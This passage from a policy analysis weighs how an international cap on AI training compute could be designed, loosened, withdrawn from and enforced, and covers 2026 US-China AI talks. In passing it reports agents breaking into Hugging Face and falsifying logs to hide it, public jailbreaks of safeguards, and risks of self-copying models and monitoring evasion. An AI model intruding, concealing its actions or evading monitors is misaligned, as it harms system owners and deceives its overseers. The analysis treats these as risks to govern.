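Finke doesn't add up the grades. One way to total them is to count high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and to weight the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, though all these numbers are invented. Progress in preparedness then comes first with 23 points, absence of incidents comes second with 21, and the other conditions with complete grades get between 17 and 19.

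The absence of incidents doesn't deserve second place among the conditions for relaxing the cap. If capped AI causes no disasters, that is little evidence of what more powerful AI would do, as Finke himself points out. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could also stage an incident. And the condition might never be met as worded, since the AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of which were attributed to malicious actors. Governments would have to agree on how many incidents to allow and how serious they could be.

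Progress in preparedness means better safety research and a society better able to cope with AI's effects. Governments could appoint a council of experts to judge this progress, but they would first have to decide what to ask it. They might ask, for example, whether lifting the cap would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. Even if governments accepted the council's answer, they might disagree about what to do, because some were more worried about unemployment or more willing to take risks.

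Narrower questions would leave less room for such disputes. Finke compares them to the Millennium Prize Problems, a published list of unsolved problems in mathematics. The council might ask for mathematical proof that an AI can't produce certain harmful outputs, though he notes that many developers treat this as out of reach. It might instead ask for a capable model whose every output researchers can explain from its internal workings, or for safeguards that testers can't defeat.

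A test that Finke describes shows how the last of these could go wrong. Developers offered testers rewards for getting an AI to answer ten forbidden questions, and after about 3,000 hours of testing nobody had answers to all ten. When the developers let the public try, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

A joint global project would end the race between companies, but it wouldn't make AI safe by itself. Its managers would still have to decide when to go further. Finke warns that such a project could become very powerful compared with any one member state. If the treaty required a particular country to take part before the cap could rise, that country could keep the cap in place by staying away.

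### Finke's five-year plan

Nobody can yet define adequate preparedness, so Finke would leave that until later. The cap would apply at once and last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would then have to agree to them. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

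Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed its members to research. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke would set binding limits first, because AI moves too fast to leave it unrestricted while experts study the problem.

The plan has a good chance of attracting signatures, for the reason Koremenos gives, but its default favours whoever wants the cap to end. A country that planned to race could reject every proposed condition, then refuse the extension. If the cap continued until the parties agreed on conditions, that country would have a reason to negotiate seriously. But a country that was behind, or that simply disliked AI, could then reject reasonable conditions for decades. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the next phase, which would help against a lone holdout, but not if the holdout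 was the United States or China.

If the cap stayed fixed for five years, better algorithms would also let developers train more capable AI within it. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of 2.4×10^26 FLOP today, about half the size of Grok 4's. Finke accepts that a compute limit alone won't stop AI from improving, but his recommendation covers only how to loosen the cap. The parties would probably need to tighten it well before the organisation had finished its work.

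### MIRI's conditions

Scher and colleagues set no end date. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that it is safer to plan for decades and stop early if alignment turns out to be easy. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include:

- an alignment research field with a record, over several years, of solving the problems it takes on;
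- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a cautious AI development project under global monitoring.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power or international stability. The draft's article on duration includes no such conditions, so a country that signed would rely on the Executive Council to recognise the right moment.

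The first two conditions are hard to test while the cap holds. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, where people couldn't recover from a failure. Years of success with weaker models would therefore be incomplete evidence, and better evidence would come from building the systems the treaty forbids. Raising the cap in small steps, with a long period of testing after each, would ease this problem but not remove it, because nobody knows which step would be the dangerous one.

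They also describe a grimmer reason to end the agreement. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between letting that project build superintelligence first and abandoning the treaty to build it themselves.

### How the United States left the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice by citing "extraordinary events", the same ground the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tighten it, cutting the permitted defensive sites from two each to one. By the late 1990s the United States wanted to loosen it to allow a limited defence against countries such as North Korea, but Russia refused.

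On 13 December 2001 President Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said the treaty kept the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. The treaty allowed withdrawal only in response to "extraordinary events". Counting a collapse from ten years earlier was a loose reading of that term, but no court or committee had the power to reject it. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and two days later the United States broke ground for missile silos in Alaska.

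The immediate damage was slight. President Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia's security. Three weeks before it took effect, the two countries signed a new treaty reducing their deployed warheads. Russia did declare itself no longer bound by START II, which banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never come into force. In 2018, when Putin unveiled weapons designed to get past American defences, he blamed the withdrawal.

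Russia could take the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty calmly because it had thousands of warheads and the United States needed two more years to install its first few interceptors. An AI treaty would offer less protection after a lawful exit, since a country with working data centres could start training at once. The other parties could resume training the same day, but only those with frontier developers would benefit.

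### How much notice?

Finke recommends four months' notice, for the sake of countries that need to leave. He imagines a non-party that has just acquired enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. He thinks the parties should be free to resume before the data centre is ready, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Koremenos and Allison Nau studied a sample of 86 agreements, in which four months was at the 28th percentile, so most treaties require longer notice.

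His reasoning assumes a high limit, where a training run at the limit takes about as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a frontier run. Under the MIRI draft's much lower limit, about 100 H100s at full speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in four months, and they would fit in an existing building. A country outside the treaty might finish its run before any party could leave, so it makes more sense to set the notice period to benefit the countries that stay.

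Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters. They say this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. The requirement would be hard to apply to the United States or China. The Executive Council must approve the custodian who receives the chips, and either country could use its seat on the Council to veto every candidate. The draft would still allow the other parties to use force against that country later.

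Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to build frontier AI had joined. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed withdrawals from later treaties. But the Washington treaty let any of its five members end it after 1936 without giving a reason, so its record supports a guaranteed first term and a long notice period more than it supports omitting a withdrawal clause.

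### Who decides what may be trained?

Under Plan A, the most important decisions would have no fixed procedure. In its scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while it works. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because a model that keeps learning may come to differ from the one that passed the safety tests. The American president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, a method is banned when most countries, weighted by bargaining power, think it is unsafe.

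The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A is only half a deal. Agreements are supposed to narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Plan A would let each government cripple the other's economy by shutting down its chips, but includes no agreed steps to take first. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to hold "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and suspects that the steps are missing because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

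A Plan A author replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt a better idea. Even without a better idea, the author argued, open research and the mutual threat to shut down chips would improve on the present race. 1a3orn answered that leaders would hesitate to sign something so loose. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a warning about an AI would come from experts who disagree with one another.

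The reply is fair as a comparison with having no treaty, but it doesn't address the hesitation. A written procedure would help, though it can fail too. For example, the United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, leaving it with too few members to hear cases by December 2019.

### By what vote?

The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council change the treaty only by consensus, which Scher and colleagues say protects the limits from short-term pressure. Consensus does protect the number itself, but a fixed number allows more capable AI every year, so a country that wants a looser cap can get one by vetoing every reduction. It could also withhold its consent to a lower cap until it received concessions on, say, tariffs. If the United States and China both gave in to their AI companies, they could raise the cap together and no other party could stop them.

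A technical body could act faster, but under the draft its director's emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. One veto would therefore restore the old, looser limit. The director serves four years and needs both governments' support for a second term, which is a reason not to offend either. Many of the staff would probably come from AI companies and might hope to return to them. A body that existed only to run the cap might also be slow to say that the cap was no longer needed.

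Another possibility is for changes to take effect unless enough parties object. A 1960 treaty on safety at sea required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment, and none of the six sets adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. So under its 1974 replacement, amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping.

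An AI treaty could lower its cap every six months to match measured algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, each reduction would divide the cap by about 1.7. If a single objection could stop a reduction, every party would again have a veto. Requiring both the United States and China to object would prevent either from blocking reductions alone. Opponents of a reduction would then try to influence the measurement instead. Companies hold much of the data, and if they persuaded the technical body that progress was threefold a year when it was sixfold, the cap would be twice as high as it should be after a year.

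The reductions would also need a stopping point. After about four years of threefold annual progress, the limit would fall to what 16 unmonitored chips can do in a week. Going lower would mean inspecting ever smaller groups of computers, and the parties should have to vote for that openly.

The cap shouldn't rise by default, because the parties can reverse a reduction that proves unnecessary but can't reliably delete every copy of a dangerous model. Some governments would see a cap that falls automatically but rises only if their rival agrees as a trap. They would be more willing to accept it if they could leave the treaty on reasonable terms. A country that had to surrender its chips to leave would probably insist on a veto over every reduction.

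## How long will a cap remain feasible, and are governments moving towards one?

Governments that see no need for a cap today may want one later, perhaps after an accident or a frightening test result. In his August 2026 paper, Barnett asks whether they could still impose one by then. He is concerned with the years before a pause, whereas Gan's agreement clock starts when the pause begins.

### What could take the option away

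Barnett assumes that governments would use something like the MIRI draft, which he co-wrote. They could do so at short notice only if they knew where the AI chips were and could check how the chips were being used. Dangerous training would also have to still need large clusters, and a catastrophically dangerous model must not already exist in anyone's hands. Politicians would have to be willing to act, both domestically and with other countries. Barnett lists 15 developments that could remove one of these conditions and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

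| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; a new and far more efficient kind of AI, or large gains from inference; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can run and spread without human help |
| Difficult | Too many untracked chips; chip factories in many more places; training across scattered sites; failed research restrictions; public dependence on AI; war or a less orderly world |
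| Reversible | Ways to fool the monitoring; company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, but by Barnett's account its refusal could lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model, which nobody can undo. Training such a model is one of the 15 developments, and eight of the other 14 could lead directly to it.

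Untracked chips are the most familiar problem. Barnett cites a CNN report from March 2026 that American prosecutors had charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s, which could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in under four hours. Legal sales also spread chips, and the number in smaller countries is growing quickly.

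If the two sides had found the chips but didn't trust the monitoring, Barnett thinks they might have to switch them off and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. They would then lose the AI services they already had as well as any future ones.

A dangerous model that could copy itself to new servers would be worse. Barnett cites a RAND report on last-resort measures, such as shutting down the internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high above the ground to disable electronics. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

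How long a cap remains feasible depends largely on which models count as catastrophically dangerous. Barnett includes any model that could cause a catastrophe, could substantially help to build one that could, or could do either if someone modified it. He says people could keep using existing AI under a cap because it isn't dangerous in this sense. But he gives no test for "substantially", and AI companies already use their models in research. On a strict reading, some existing models could already count as dangerous, so part of the opportunity to set a cap before such models exist may be gone.

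### When would it be too late?

Barnett gives no date and no probability. He says nobody knows, for instance, how many untracked chips would be too many.

A rough calculation for better algorithms, one of Barnett's 15 developments, shows how widely the time could vary. Barnett says that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Suppose that training such a model takes 5×10^26 FLOP today, as much as Grok 4 (nobody knows the real figure), and that the card is a sixth as fast as an H100. The card could perform about 5×10^21 FLOP in a year, so training would have to become 100,000 times as efficient for the card to finish in that time. Reaching that efficiency would take 10.5 years if efficiency tripled each year, the lowest rate Barnett cites, and 2.8 years if it rose 60-fold each year, the highest.

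The MIRI draft would face this problem sooner. After 6.3 years of threefold annual progress, or 1.7 years of 60-fold annual progress, the 16 H100s it leaves unmonitored could train the same model in a year. These figures probably understate the time it would take, since small groups of chips lack the memory for very large models and the fastest progress may not last. They also leave out the other 14 developments, any of which could come first.

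Barnett concludes that governments should act early rather than wait for a clear signal. That is sensible, but the same argument could have been made in 2023 and could still be made in 2030, so a finance ministry can't use it to decide how much to spend this year.

The paper also concentrates on what could make a cap infeasible, although some changes could make one more feasible. Harack and colleagues thought that about five years of serious work would let states verify what data centres compute. Barnett himself says that leaders who would reject intrusive inspections today might accept them if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. A cap may therefore become technically harder and politically easier at the same time. Governments would then have only a short period when they both wanted a cap and could enforce it, and those that had prepared would be much better able to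 use that period.

### Five preparations

Barnett recommends five preparations. Two of them, finding existing AI chips and developing monitoring devices, are also among the early steps Scher and colleagues propose. Barnett would add location checks that chip owners couldn't turn off, and would encourage small customers to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying their own. He would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated by selling chipmaking equipment only to places likely to accept inspections later.

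Governments would make developers report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and would protect employees who raised concerns. Finally, the United States and China would begin telling each other where their main data centres are and what their newest models can do.

Barnett describes the costs as relatively small but doesn't estimate them. Reporting and research are probably inexpensive. The drawbacks of steering small buyers towards rented chips are less clearly minor, because universities and start-ups would depend more on a few large companies. Some of those companies build frontier AI themselves, and Barnett lists their growing political influence among the threats to a cap.

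Most of this would be useful even to a government that only wanted to slow AI down or impose particular safety methods, which would still have to know who was training what. It would be less useful to a government that relied on lawsuits and companies' own safety reports.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The two governments have started on the last of these preparations. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) match on all these points.

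The United States and China differ on terminology. The White House uses the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not the systems that treaty drafters want to prevent. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using the term "artificial intelligence".

The September agreement is similar to the hotlines and notifications that can come before arms limits or take their place. It isn't a cap, because it sets no limit on training, chips or capability and doesn't require either country to slow down.

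Even the incident channel needs much more work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. They would be likely to use the channel if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, Washington would want to persuade Beijing quickly that it wasn't an attack.

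Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That would be valuable, but neither government would learn through it about a large training run that had gone smoothly. They would need the notices of training runs in the MIRI draft's second stage for that.

### Did the November talks take place?

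Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described his plans in a speech on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unconfirmed whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. News reports describe the presidents' conversation, not a meeting of specialists on testing or incidents. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry gave 13 November as the date of the first meeting of a new trade board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

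Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards were a good thing. *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions. The next day, he announced in Washington that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what they would contain, when negotiations would start or how the rules would apply.

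### The understanding on military decisions

Bessent was more specific about military AI. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this.

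Bessent described the understanding in two ways. In one, humans would be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" would begin without a person. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. "Involved" is also vague, since it could include an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine.

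In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent by affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. The 2026 understanding covers far more military activity but rests on one official's account of a conversation.

It also restricts only how armed forces use AI. A country could build a superintelligence, connect it to all the country's weapons and still comply, as long as a person gave the order to attack.

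### Where the two governments stand

Trump opposes international limits on AI. VOA reports that he has declared that the United States rejects "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He argues that regulation would hold back American companies and help China get ahead. In Shenzhen he also said that AI has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

These positions may be consistent if he objects mainly to international bodies and would accept rules he negotiated with Xi himself. The MIRI draft, with its two-member council, would suit that preference better than a United Nations agency would. But the draft is meant to stop AI from advancing, which is hard to distinguish from stifling it.

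Bessent sees no conflict between the talks and the race. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

China's stated position sounds more favourable to joint control. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to guard together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. China also opposes the chip restrictions, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. A cap could fit these principles if it were equal,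 but not if it preserved an American lead. China hasn't said in any of these statements that it would accept a limit on training, and a country that is behind has reason to favour cooperation even if it would never agree to stop.

American chip policy could make a later cap easier or harder to enforce. Export controls and Trump's promise to stop American companies from building data centres abroad would keep more chips where one government could find them. But Bessent says China is ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If China catches up, inspectors will have more factories to watch and the United States will have less to withhold. Chinese factories would be a smaller problem if China had joined the treaty and declared them.

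### Is a limit likely?

Chan calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He thinks Trump is willing to talk because Trump is confident that America is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He said the United States leads, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. In Gan's terms, a close follower also leaves a shorter response window, which is another obstacle to a deal.

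Other analysts hope for gradual improvement. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Barnett sees the START inspections as a precedent for agreement between suspicious rivals.

The sceptics have the better evidence for the next year or two, since neither government has proposed a limit. Predictions beyond that are less reliable. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, and eight weeks later he promised joint ones. He could reverse himself again just as quickly, but political positions on AI are clearly less settled than those on nuclear weapons were in the 1970s.

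### Company leaders

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, suggested that developers could agree, with the backing of an international organisation, to limit how fast frontier AI capability grew each year. They wanted time to make AI safe and time for society to adjust. This was a growth cap, though they gave no rate.

On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". He wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a system a thousand times more capable than they were, and that researchers must leave the "default path". VOA's account mentions no treaty among his suggestions. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and went much further, demanding a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

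A company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up little until its rivals agree, so its lobbying is better evidence of its intentions. Barnett expects the companies to fight restraint, because the people who run them tend to believe in advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it. He cites a report that one AI company had apparently funded an AI-written news site that attacked the industry's critics. A company's leader could sincerely want a common limit and still oppose a national law that left foreign competitors free to continue.

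### What scientists from both countries have proposed

Chinese and Western scientists have been more specific than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, issued a statement in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. They proposed five "red lines". No AI system should:

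- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
- be able to mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

These are capability limits, so here too a test may come too late or miss what a model can do. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that the fourth line may be the hardest to enforce. The first is closest to what the treaty drafters want, since it would restrict AI systems from building more capable successors. But it would allow self-improvement that people had approved and assisted, which could include much of the automated research that worries Barnett.

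The scientists also asked governments to register models and training runs above set levels of compute or capability, but gave no figures for those levels. At a meeting in Venice that September, the group added emergency planning, in which national safety authorities would agree on warning signs and how to respond to them. A government could adopt registration alone, as Barnett recommends, and later exchange the registers with a rival. The Beijing statement leaves the difficult parts of a treaty, such as foreign inspections and penalties, largely to others.

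### What the public supports

Americans generally prefer caution when pollsters ask them to choose. In April and May 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development, or seek the fastest possible development, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

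Neither result shows that Americans would support a treaty. Both surveys are more than a year old. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried mainly about stolen passwords would also have chosen the rules. Neither question asked people to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, the loss of the American lead, or a cap that might last for decades. Support could fall once opponents started advertising against those terms, or rise after a serious accident.

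Recent votes are no easier to interpret. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed unrestrained data centre growth at the November 2026 midterm elections, but communities have objected to noise and environmental damage. Moving a data centre to another state would satisfy many of those voters without reducing the country's computing power.
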